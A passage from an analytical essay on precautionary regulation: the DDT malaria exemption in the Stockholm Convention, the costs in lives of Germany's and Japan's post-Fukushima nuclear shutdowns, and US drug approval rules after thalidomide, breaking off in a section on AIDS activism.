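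Uganda faced pressure over trade as well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *DDT Saves Lives in Fight against Malaria*, an advocacy piece from another American free-market group, accuses the European Union of threatening sanctions against Ugandan farm produce if the country returned to DDT. It says the EU worried that corrupt officials would sell the insecticide to farmers and that residues would end up in food. Such diversion is a real weakness of any exemption that depends on who uses a product. Uganda tried DDT in two districts in 2008, until its High Court stopped the spraying. The order was later lifted, but Uganda never resumed.

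None of these obstacles was a ban in rich countries' own law on using DDT against malaria. An exemption removes a legal barrier, but it gives an aid agency no reason to spend money on a product that voters at home know as a poison. The agency takes the criticism if something goes wrong, while the people DDT would protect live elsewhere and cannot vote in the donor country. Thomas Jukes predicted something like this in 1971, and on this point he was largely right.

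USAID had held back because of environmental concerns, but in 2006 it announced plans to spend nearly $10 million spraying DDT and 11 other insecticides in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Zambia, according to KFF Health News' *USAID This Year To Begin Using DDT for Malaria Control* (2006). An official told The Washington Times (2006) that the agency considered DDT "safe when used correctly". In September, Arata Kochi, the new head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, publicly endorsed indoor spraying with DDT. His statement changed no country's law, but ministries and donors could now point to the world's main health authority when someone objected.

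No one knows how many people died because donors held back. The number depends on what donors paid for in the meantime, which was largely bed nets. In 2003 The Christian Science Monitor reported that most malaria experts considered nets far less effective than spraying. The World Health Organization now recommends both for large-scale use, and nets often cost less per person protected. For Roger Bate's "millions" to be right, DDT would have had to prevent millions more deaths than the nets did.

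### The argument over the treaty

At the height of the epidemic in KwaZulu-Natal, governments were negotiating a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, a class of long-lasting chemicals that includes DDT. When the final talks opened in Johannesburg on 4 December 2000, some 260 environmental groups were demanding action to eliminate DDT.

Attaran and Maharaj (2000), in *Doctoring malaria, badly*, called that demand "stunningly naive". Amir Attaran was a specialist in health and international law at Harvard, and Maharaj later studied the epidemic. They argued that house spraying was cheap and highly effective, that there was no evidence it harmed anyone, and that little of the insecticide escaped outdoors. Sprayers apply two grams per square metre of wall. Louisiana's rejected 1975 request would have put five pounds on every acre of cotton, enough to spray about 1,100 square metres of wall,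 or the inside of several houses.

Richard Liroff, who ran the World Wildlife Fund's project on alternatives to DDT, replied in the same issue of the *BMJ*. His commentary appeared under a heading stating that reduction and elimination "should proceed slowly", and he warned that the treaty raised questions of fairness between countries. By then, a leading environmental campaigner was not asking for an immediate ban. He and his opponents still disagreed about whether the treaty should aim to end DDT use, and Attaran and Maharaj objected to restricting DDT as well as banning it.

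Later evidence has undermined Attaran and Maharaj's claim about safety. Spraying a small quantity of insecticide in a house can still expose the family that sleeps there to more than a small dose. The World Health Organization later found that in some areas exposure from house spraying exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and the sprayers themselves. *DDT for malaria control* (2026), by researchers in South Africa and Canada, links higher levels of DDT and its breakdown product in men's blood to chemical changes in their sperm that may affect which genes are active. Some of the men lived in Limpopo, one of the South African provinces with malaria. This association doesn't prove that anyone fell ill.

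The American delegation led the drafting of the malaria exemption. *Developing an international consensus on DDT* (Walker, Ricciardone and Jensen, 2003) describes a working group under the US health department that brought together malaria researchers, aid officials, pesticide regulators, diplomats and the military's pest-control board. The group collected evidence on where DDT still worked, how it affected people, and whether countries could afford alternatives. It also consulted countries that used DDT, environmental and health groups, and the World Health Organization. The people who would need the exemption therefore influenced its wording, which may be why it is so easy to use.

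### How the exemption works

The Stockholm Convention came into force in 2004 and now has 185 member countries plus the European Union. Its Annex B covers chemicals that members must restrict but may keep for stated purposes. For DDT, the only lasting purpose is "disease vector control", which means controlling insects that carry disease.

The annex requires countries to eliminate DDT but exempts those on a public register. A country joins the register by notifying the treaty's secretariat that it intends to make or use DDT, and it needs no one's permission. If an unregistered country decides during an epidemic that it needs DDT, it must notify the secretariat "as soon as possible", and the secretariat adds it to the register immediately. This rule would not have delayed KwaZulu-Natal's return to DDT in March 2000.

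Registered countries must follow the World Health Organization's guidelines, and they may use DDT only when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available". In 2000 deltamethrin was safe enough and affordable for South Africa, and it worked in many other places. It didn't work in northern KwaZulu-Natal, so using DDT there would have met the test. A country could also use DDT if a newer insecticide killed the resistant mosquitoes but cost too much. Each country initially decides for itself whether it meets the test, which keeps the exemption quick but also lets a government go on using DDT out of habit.

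The main check on this is publicity. Annex B requires each country that uses DDT to report every three years how much it used, under what conditions, and how that use fitted into its disease control plans. The Conference of the Parties, made up of the member countries, must review the continued need for DDT at least every three years. It set up an expert group in 2005 to assess the evidence. Because the conference now meets about every two years, it has made the review part of every ordinary meeting, as the Stockholm Convention's record of ten successive evaluations shows. Reporting has also become more frequent. The Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires*, updated in 2025, gave countries until 30 June 2026 to report on the previous two years.

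The wording of these reviews has steadily tightened, although the legal test has stayed the same. In 2007 the conference concluded that countries using DDT might need to continue until they had suitable alternatives. By 2019 the members of the Stockholm Convention accepted the need only "in specific settings", and in 2025 "only in very specific settings", a phrase that appears in the notice for the convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* (2026).

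Countries do not always comply. The 2019 decision reminded them to notify the secretariat and urged those on the register to answer the questionnaire. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 but had never joined the register.

The malaria exemption has a review clause but no sunset clause, so it continues for each country until that country withdraws or the members amend the treaty. The same annex also lets a country use DDT inside a closed industrial process to make other chemicals, but that permission ends after ten years unless the country gives fresh notice.

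At the fifth conference, in 2011, the European Union tried to add a timeline for ending DDT use. African countries and India refused, according to Africa Fighting Malaria, Bate's campaign group. The group called the EU's demand offensive, saying the EU was also proposing to cut funding for alternatives. The group is not neutral, but its objection to a timeline without funding is sound. A fixed date would have pushed manufacturers and ministries to find substitutes sooner, but people in malarial areas would have borne the risk of failure without any control over whether the substitutes arrived.

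### Why DDT use fell

Countries used 6,170 tonnes of DDT against disease in 2008 and 369 tonnes in 2023, a fall of 94%. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025), most of whom serve on the treaty's expert group, report these figures in *DDT: last mile in the global phase-out*. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were still using DDT against disease in 2023.

The treaty probably doesn't account for the whole decline, because DDT use peaked four years after it came into force. Nearly half of the fall happened between 2008 and 2009, when the total dropped to 3,441 tonnes. Ethiopia had used 1,445 tonnes in 2008 and began switching to deltamethrin in 2009 because its main malaria mosquito had become resistant to DDT. That could explain up to half of the one-year drop. Some of the rest may be an artefact, because the figures up to 2008 come from a World Health Organization survey and the later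 ones from the expert group's reports.

Since 2015, most of the decline in DDT use has come from India, long the largest user by far. Combined use in the other countries was low and roughly constant, so India's reasons for using less largely explain the global decline. In 2016 India stopped using DDT against the sandflies that carry visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, because the sandflies had become resistant. Some of its malaria mosquitoes were resistant too. India also distributed more treated nets, switched to other insecticides, and had fewer malaria cases.

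The reasons differ from one country to the next:

| Country | Last reported use | What explains its position |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 2009 | Resistant mosquitoes |
| Mauritius | 2010 | Eliminated malaria; keeps 5 tonnes for emergencies |
| Namibia | 2020 | Resistance emerged that year |
| India | 2023 | Resistance, nets, other insecticides, government policy |
| South Africa | 2023 | Still needs DDT because alternatives cost more |
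| Zimbabwe | 2023 | Largest African user, at about 158 tonnes a year; cost, and fear of resistance to alternatives |

The treaty did contribute to the phase-out. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped India's state-owned DDT manufacturer move into making bed nets and a bacterial insecticide that kills larvae. In 2022 the expert group began holding joint meetings with the registered countries about phasing out DDT, and five of them have since left the register. But four of those five had not used DDT since 2004 or earlier, so their departure did little to reduce spraying. Van den Berg and colleagues think the phase-out could have gone faster if this targeted help had started sooner, and that delay is probably the main drawback of having had no deadline.

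Better substitutes also became available. Between 2004 and 2024, the number of active ingredients approved by the World Health Organization for house spraying rose from five to ten, and the number of approved net products rose from two to 27. Some of the new nets combine two insecticides and work well against mosquitoes that resist pyrethroids.

The newest wall sprays cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT. Insecticide is only about a quarter of the cost of a spraying programme, so using the newer sprays raises the cost per person protected by 16% to 24%. A programme with a fixed budget would cover roughly 14% to 20% fewer people. Lack of money has already reduced spraying of every kind. The share of the world's population at risk of malaria that is protected by spraying fell from 5.3% in 2010 to 1.6% in 2023. Some of the fall in DDT use therefore reflects houses going unsprayed.

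### The position in 2026

South Africa still treats insecticide resistance as a reason to keep DDT. A parliamentary document from about 2021, on the People's Assembly website, says that *A. funestus* remains highly resistant to pyrethroids and that using DDT in some houses and pyrethroids in others slows the spread of resistance to either. Munhenga and colleagues identified 16 species among the mosquitoes they trapped at Mamfene between 2019 and 2021. *A. funestus* was not among them, but they found low-level resistance to DDT in *Anopheles arabiensis*, now the province's main carrier of malaria. They do not think this affects malaria control yet. If the resistance spreads and strengthens, DDT will stop working there even if the treaty still allows its use.

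Malaria has surged across the region. Terra Daily's *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa* (2026) reports that January 2026 cases in Mpumalanga, another South African province where teams spray houses, were four times the number a year earlier, and that some residents still refuse to let the sprayers in. Zimbabwe's cases almost doubled in the first quarter. In allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), the South African malaria researcher Jaishree Raman blames floods, the end of US funding in 2025, resistance to drugs and insecticides, and an average 18% cut in Global Fund allocations.

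The early figures offer little evidence that the retreat from DDT caused this rise in cases, though people will probably blame it again. Cases rose steeply in Mozambique and Namibia, which stopped using DDT in 2015 and 2020 respectively, but they also rose in South Africa and Zimbabwe, which were still using it at the last count. A proper test would compare districts with similar flooding and different insecticides. The aid cuts are a more plausible danger, because they make it harder for poorer countries to pay for the substitutes.

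South Africa and Zimbabwe may soon have nowhere to buy DDT, despite their legal right to use it, if the world's last DDT factory closes before they can afford an alternative. The factory belongs to an Indian state-owned company and now produces only for export. India told the expert group that it would stop using DDT itself from April 2025, and has asked how long it needs to keep the plant open. Registered countries met in Geneva in May 2026 for the Stockholm Convention's *4th meeting of the Intersessional Process of consultations on DDT (IP4)* to work on their phase-out plans, and the expert group was due to meet there in September. The conference will next decide in 2027 whether the world still needs DDT.

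## Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and caused a meltdown. Germany took eight of its own reactors offline four days later, and by May 2012 Japan had none running. Economists attribute thousands of deaths to these decisions, whereas nobody has managed to count the people who died because donors would not pay for DDT.

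### What the two governments ordered

After Fukushima, Germany returned to a nuclear phase-out plan it had recently abandoned. Around 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closure until the 2030s. After the accident, some 250,000 people protested, and Merkel suspended the extensions and took the eight older reactors offline for testing. By the end of May, her government had decided to keep those eight shut and close the other nine in stages by 2022.

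The law set a shutdown deadline for each reactor. A reactor could not stay open longer by passing a safety test, and the law scheduled no review of the deadlines. Its one exemption let the grid regulator keep a single closed reactor in reserve until 2013, but the regulator chose not to. Parliament eventually let the last three reactors run until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

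Japan never passed a phase-out law, but its reactors have to stop for routine inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the authorities did not let them start again. Two later ran for a little over a year from July 2012 under interim tests. In July 2013 a new regulator introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and reactors that met them could return to service. But the regulator had no deadline for its decisions, and the first reactor to restart under the new standards, in Kyushu, did so only in August 2015.

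### What would have run in Germany without the shutdown

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses a model trained to predict how much electricity each power plant would generate under given conditions. Simply comparing Germany before and after 2011 would give a misleading estimate of the phase-out's effects, because renewable capacity more than doubled by 2017 and coal became much cheaper.

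They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the data by variables such as demand and a plant's fuel cost. The training data were about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017, the only years with hourly figures for individual plants. The inputs also included the weather, each plant's characteristics and the availability of other plants. They treated each cross-border connection as a power plant so that imports could change too.

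They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the actual conditions and once assuming that the ten reactors closed by 2017 had kept running at an average of 80% of capacity. In the second run, they subtracted those reactors' output from the demand the remaining plants had to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the shutdown.

On data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly operating rates and 93% in their annual averages. The annual figure matters more because the health estimates depend on how much a plant emits over a year. But the method does not produce conventional margins of error, and the model was trained on years in which most of the ten reactors were already closed.

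By this estimate, the shutdown removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas together replaced about a third.

The 80% assumption looks high. At that rate the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have supplied 6.7 gigawatts, but Jarvis and colleagues found that nuclear output fell by only about 5 gigawatts between the twelve months before the closures and the twelve months after. Two of the eight, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had been out of service with faults since before the accident. They might have come back, but if they would not have, the study overstates the loss from the first closures by as much as a third.

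### From 1,100 deaths to a cost in dollars

Jarvis and colleagues estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They multiplied each plant's extra output by its emissions rate, then multiplied the resulting emissions by the health damage per tonne in that area. They took the damage figures largely from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal power.

The estimated net cost of Germany's nuclear shutdowns was about $12.2 billion a year. Deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of this, with each life valued at $7.9 million. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, more expensive electricity production $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion, while the accident and waste risks that Germany avoided reduced the total by $0.2 billion.

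They also estimated the deaths from air monitor readings near the plants and got a cost of $4.3 billion a year, equivalent to about 540 deaths. They call the two results "remarkably consistent", which is hard to accept when one is twice the other. But they have a good reason to prefer the higher figure, because the monitor estimate counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, and fine particles travel much further.

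The journal version has a lower total. In its abstract, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Converting $12.2 billion into euros at the 2017 rate gives nearly €11 billion, so the currency explains only a small part of the difference. The abstract gives no reason for the rest. The figures in the working paper do show which assumptions could lower the total that far:

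| Change to the working paper's assumptions | Net cost a year |
|---|---|
| None | $12.2 billion |
| The shutdown led to extra investment in renewables | $10.4 billion |
| Accident and waste risk is ten times the usual estimate | $10.4 billion |
| Deaths estimated from air monitors | $7.8 billion |
| A life valued at $3 million | $6.4 billion |
| A life valued at $3 million and ten times the risk | $4.6 billion |

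The working paper gives the totals for renewables and for the lower value of life, and the others follow from its figures by subtraction. The value placed on a life makes the largest difference to the total, but choosing a value below $7.9 million doesn't reduce the 1,100 deaths.

In a 2025 report, WePlanet, a pro-nuclear campaign group, put the toll at 24,000 premature deaths. At 1,100 deaths a year, the toll from 2011 to 2025 would be about 16,000. Germany closed more reactors after 2017, which would raise the annual figure, but it also burned less coal, which would lower it.

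### The accident that Germany may have avoided

The $0.2 billion credited for avoided risk is the easiest figure to dispute, because nobody knows how likely a German meltdown was. Jarvis and colleagues therefore calculated how likely one would have to be for the shutdown to break even. They assumed that without the 2011 decision the reactors would have closed ten years later, by 2032. At $12 billion a year, the cost over 21 years is about $250 billion. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion, so the shutdown breaks even only if it removed at least a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale.

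One cited study estimates a 50% chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors. Germany had fewer than 4% of those reactors, which implies a chance of 1% or less over the 21 years. Even if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, the chance would have to be about 9% to justify it. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could well cost more than Fukushima did, but at a 1% chance it would have to cost about nine times as much to justify the phase-out.

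Averages like these leave out part of what people fear. A government may reasonably pay extra to rule out a disaster that could make a region uninhabitable, just as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. But according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), the government made no cost-benefit assessment. The same commentary accepts that the study's assumptions are open to criticism, but concludes that the gap between costs and benefits is too wide for that to matter. It also suggests that the government would probably have made the same decision even with these figures, because deaths spread across a country carry less political weight than one televised catastrophe.

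### Cheap coal and the defenders' case

German coal and gas plants cost about the same to run in 2011. Over the next four years coal prices fell steeply while gas prices rose, so coal plants generated most of the extra electricity, and hard coal accounts for roughly 80% of the added deaths. With stricter limits on chimney emissions or a higher carbon price, the same reactor closures would have killed fewer people. Germany scheduled its reactors to close before its coal plants, even though the reactors were cleaner. It did not decide to phase out coal until 2020, and then set a deadline of 2038.

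That shifts some, but not all, of the blame to the choice of substitute. When the government took eight reactors offline in a single week, only existing fossil-fuel plants and imports could immediately replace their output. It had much more freedom to choose substitutes for the reactors it closed later, because it announced those closures years in advance.

Germany was already subsidising wind and solar power heavily before the 2011 decision, so most of the same wind and solar farms would have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Defenders of the phase-out often answer that renewables replaced nuclear power, and the totals seem to support them. Between 2010 and 2017 German coal output stayed roughly level, and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. But these totals don't show how far coal output would have fallen with the reactors still running. The 2011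 decision did lead the government to raise its renewables target for 2020 from 30% to 35% of electricity. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for the extra output in the renewables scenario, the estimated cost fell by only $1.8 billion.

Defenders of Germany's shutdown also commonly cite cost. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that nuclear plants are too expensive for Germany, that plants designed to run all the time are of little use on a grid full of wind and solar power, and that dry summers make reactors unreliable. These are good reasons not to build new reactors, but much weaker reasons to close reactors that Germany had already paid for and that cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. Keeping all 17 running for longer would have required about €8.5 billion of investment, roughly the highest published estimate of what the shutdown cost in a single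 year.

The most effective reply disputes the counterfactual that Jarvis and colleagues use, in which all ten reactors ran until at least 2017. The extension that Merkel cancelled was recent, and under the older plan some of the oldest reactors would have closed during those years anyway. Compared with that plan, the 2011 decision caused fewer deaths. The original phase-out caused the rest, so the total is unchanged, but two governments share responsibility for it.

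### Japan's electricity bills

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) looked for deaths from cold homes, rather than dirty air, in 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014.

Each region of Japan had a single electricity company, which needed the government's permission to raise its prices. With the reactors closed, the companies burned more imported fuel, and fossil fuels' share of generation rose from 62% to 88%. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, which had relied on nuclear power, but only 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors.

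A 10% rise in the price of electricity cut household consumption by about 3%. The cut came around two months after the rise because people learned of the new price from their bills. It was clearer in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, so using less of it meant colder rooms.

Cold weather kills mainly through heart and circulatory disease. Neidell and colleagues found that a day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.7%, and that each freezing hour was roughly a third deadlier when electricity cost 10% more. They found no such price effect at milder temperatures. This supports their explanation that people heat their homes less when electricity costs more, since a slightly cooler room does little harm on a mild day.

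Higher electricity prices led to an estimated 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so scaling the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

That last step assumes that the rest of the country has the same weather and responds to prices in the same way. But cities in the Hokkaido region have about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region, and northern homes more often burn kerosene or gas. The result still holds when the northern regions are left out. The spending data also cover only households of two or more people, so they exclude old people living alone, who are probably among those most at risk from a cold home.

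The shutdown was also only partly responsible for the price rise. Okinawa's 14% increase must have had other causes, such as the high price of oil. If prices elsewhere would have risen by the same amount anyway, the closures caused only about half to two-thirds of the increase in Hokkaido, Tokyo and Kansai, the region around Osaka. This crude adjustment lowers the national death toll from 4,500 to between 2,300 and 2,900.

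### Did the shutdown kill more people than the accident?

In the abstract of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an early version of the same study, Neidell and colleagues wrote that the shutdown had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". In the 2021 journal version, retitled *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, they dropped that comparison from the abstract but kept it in the introduction.

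The paper's comparison is weaker than it looks. Its introduction compares 4,500 deaths from higher electricity prices with 130, a projection of how many people will eventually die from the radiation. Later, the paper adds that an estimated 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation by March 2015. That brings the accident's total to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths that higher prices are estimated to have caused in the 21 cities. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on scaling up the estimate for those cities to the whole country. Some scaling up is clearly right, since people outside the big cities paid higher prices too. The claim probably holds, but by a factor of two or three rather than thirty-five.

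Comparing the deaths from cold with the deaths from the accident is also the wrong test of the policy, because closing the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be weighed against the risk of another accident if the reactors had kept running, which Neidell and colleagues did not estimate. Japan had a better reason to stop its reactors than Germany did, because it had just learned that its defences against tsunamis were inadequate. But most of the increase in electricity prices came between 2012 and 2014, when a faster restart process could have limited it.

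Price increases also depended on which fuel replaced nuclear power. The regions of Hokkaido and Shikoku had relied on nuclear power almost equally, but prices rose more in Hokkaido because it replaced more of the lost output with expensive oil. Shikoku relied more on coal, which kept bills down but presumably made the air dirtier, a harm that Neidell and colleagues did not measure. In Germany the effect on bills was small. Wholesale prices rose by 3.9% but make up only about a quarter of what households pay, so few Germans can have turned down the heating because of the shutdown.

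Japan could also have kept its reactors closed and helped older people pay their winter bills. Money was already short because replacement fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income. But this help would have prevented deaths without restarting an uninspected reactor.

### Where the three countries stand in 2026

Germany no longer has nuclear power, but it is again debating whether to restart its plants. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026, according to *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a series by Taiwan's Central News Agency, while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly opposed it. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that in June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible". They know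 the plants well, but their careers in the industry may also incline them to favor a restart.

Japan had no phase-out law to repeal, so it has been able to restart reactors one at a time. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024. In February 2025 the government adopted an energy plan under which nuclear power would supply about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2040.

Belgium has formally reversed its nuclear phase-out. A 2003 law required all seven of its reactors to close. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated with the operator, Engie, to keep the two newest running until 2035. Both went through a safety review and a long overhaul in 2025. In May of that year, parliament voted by a large majority to repeal the phase-out and the ban on new reactors. Three reactors had closed by then, and two more closed later that year despite the repeal.

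The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven of the country's reactors. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports that it has halted the dismantling of the closed ones, and that critics worry about safety and cost. Talks with Engie have twice missed their deadline, mainly because the two sides disagree about the price. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) gives the new deadline as 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

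## US drug approval after thalidomide and the faster route for serious diseases

Since 1962, the United States has required companies to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Critics say that tens of thousands of patients died waiting for drugs held up by this rule. Unlike Belgium, which repealed its nuclear phase-out after an energy crisis, the United States has kept its restriction. In 1992 it added an exemption for serious diseases, which lets a company sell a drug early if it finishes the proof afterwards.

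### What Congress added in 1962

Thalidomide was a German sedative that also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It caused deformed limbs and other defects in about 10,000 babies. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed approval over reports of nerve damage.

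Kelsey was using powers over drug safety that Congress had granted in 1938. The law that followed the disaster began as a bill to control drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating. The bill had stalled, but after thalidomide both houses unanimously passed a new version which, according to *Orphans in the Market*, had lost most of its measures on price competition. These Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to show in well-controlled trials that a drug was effective.

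Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, conclude that the 1962 requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. They are right about proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide was an effective sedative, but two other changes were relevant. Before 1962 a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected, so a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. The amendments required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. They also imposed strict controls on experimental drugs. Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, report that some 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide as an "experimental" drug, 624 of them reported as pregnant. These experiments were mostly marketing, and the records were so poor that nobody could trace everyone who had received the drug.

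President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award for her caution. Edgar and Rothman argue that other officials learned from this to be cautious too, since no one received an award for approving a good drug quickly.

### The drug lag

By the 1970s, critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that useful medicines reached American patients later than Europeans, or never. In 1960, developing a drug took a couple of years and a few million dollars. By the late 1970s, it took most of a decade, and estimates of the cost ranged from $24 million to nearly $100 million.

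In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the damage. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He predicted 41 a year, about the same as in the 1950s, but companies actually introduced 16.

That alone doesn't show that patients lost anything, because the law was supposed to keep useless drugs off the market. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that the remaining drugs were better. If doctors stop prescribing a drug once they find it useless, its sales should fall after the first few years, and new drugs should hold their sales better once the FDA has screened out the bad ones. He found that new drugs did not hold their sales better after the law, and that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective made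 up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before. He put the yearly cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million and the benefit at about $100 million, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, concedes several weaknesses in this argument in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). The number of new drugs started to fall some months before the amendments took effect, and it fell in other countries too. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman's partial answer was that the American total fell 54% relative to the British one. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, American companies would have introduced about 35 new drugs a year instead of 41, and the amendments would still account for roughly 19 of the 25 missing drugs.

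The objection to using sales as a measure of value is harder to answer. Worthless patent medicines had been very profitable. When the FDA reviewed drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, it removed those without scientific proof of effectiveness, even though many doctors would have testified that the drugs helped their patients. If doctors can misjudge drugs that badly from experience, steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works, and Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is probably too low.

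### Lives lost to delay

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and, with Louis Lasagna, found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from. Government auditors later confirmed part of this criticism, finding that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four of the five foreign countries they examined. According to Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the auditors attributed the excessive American delays to bureaucratic hold-ups and poor communication.

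Wardell's most striking estimate, made in 1978, was that the heart drug practolol, a beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA approved it. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) had reported a trial of 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. Significantly fewer people died among those who took practolol, although nearly all the benefit went to patients with damage to the front of the heart. But the investigators had to stop the trial early because the drug was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen, and they recommended a different beta blocker.

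Britain had largely stopped using practolol by the time Wardell made his estimate, because the maker had withdrawn it from general use. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims. The United States had nearly four times Britain's population, so with similar use it might have had close to 4,000 claims. In the case of practolol, the FDA's caution protected Americans from a real danger.

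The charge is stronger when applied to beta blockers in general. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, and only for limited uses. American doctors could legally have prescribed it to prevent second heart attacks, but they were reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. In November 1981, seven months after the decisive trial was published, the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks, and estimated that it would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the seven-month wait, or 45,000 to 70,000 if the delay is counted from the first clinical evidence in 1974.

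Both figures assume that doctors would have given the drug to everyone who could benefit as soon as the FDA allowed it. The larger one also assumes that the FDA should have acted on evidence that was still incomplete, some of it from practolol. Some patients probably did die because the FDA took seven months over such an important drug, but fewer than 4,000.

Gieringer also estimated more generally that delaying all new drugs by one year causes 37,000 to 76,000 additional American deaths per decade. The estimate is based on the fall in deaths from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977, and on informed guesses about how much of the fall was due to drugs. But most of those drugs came out before 1962, and for some of them approval was not the main obstacle. In the early 1960s, effective drugs for high blood pressure were on sale, but only about 12%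 of people with the condition had it under control. That figure rose above 40% only after a public education campaign, so delaying approval by a year would not have delayed all of the benefit by a year.

Critics still make this charge. In a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, Charles Hooper and David Henderson blame the 1962 law for "six decades of lost lives". The same passage appears in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*.

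Mulligan, who was chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Trump, looked for newer evidence, partly in generics, the cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired. After the FDA made competition a priority in 2017, it approved 1,754 generics in two years, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Drug prices, which had been rising faster than other prices, fell relative to them. But they fell even further over the next two years, when approvals dropped to 1,475, so faster approval can't be the whole explanation. Mulligan estimates that the net benefit of easier entry from 2012 to 2020 was about 1% of what drugs earn under patent, probably less than the loss Peltzman found. Because the active ingredient in a generic has already passed the FDA's tests, this evidence concerns the cost of paperwork rather than the value of proving that a drug works.

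Mulligan's other test was the Covid-19 vaccines. Their quick authorisation in 2020 brought enormous benefits, but here too the companies had run large trials first. Mulligan's more original point is that a strict rule can increase the use of untested products, a possibility neither side had paid much attention to in the 1970s. While people waited for approved treatments, many took remedies outside the FDA's control that might be useless or dangerous.

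### How AIDS changed the politics

Academic criticism had little effect on the law. Vogel (1989), in *AIDS and the politics of drug lag*, writes that the law's critics had almost no political influence until the late 1980s. Drug companies lobbied to change it, but consumer groups and their allies in Congress blocked them. Patients who might have benefited from an unapproved drug usually did not know it existed.

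People with AIDS, who were mostly young and expected to die, followed experimental treatments closely. In 1988, protesters demanding faster access to drugs lay down outside the FDA's headquarters beside painted tombstones, one of which read "I got the Placebo". Drug companies had wanted the same thing for years, and the *Wall Street Journal* supported the protesters.

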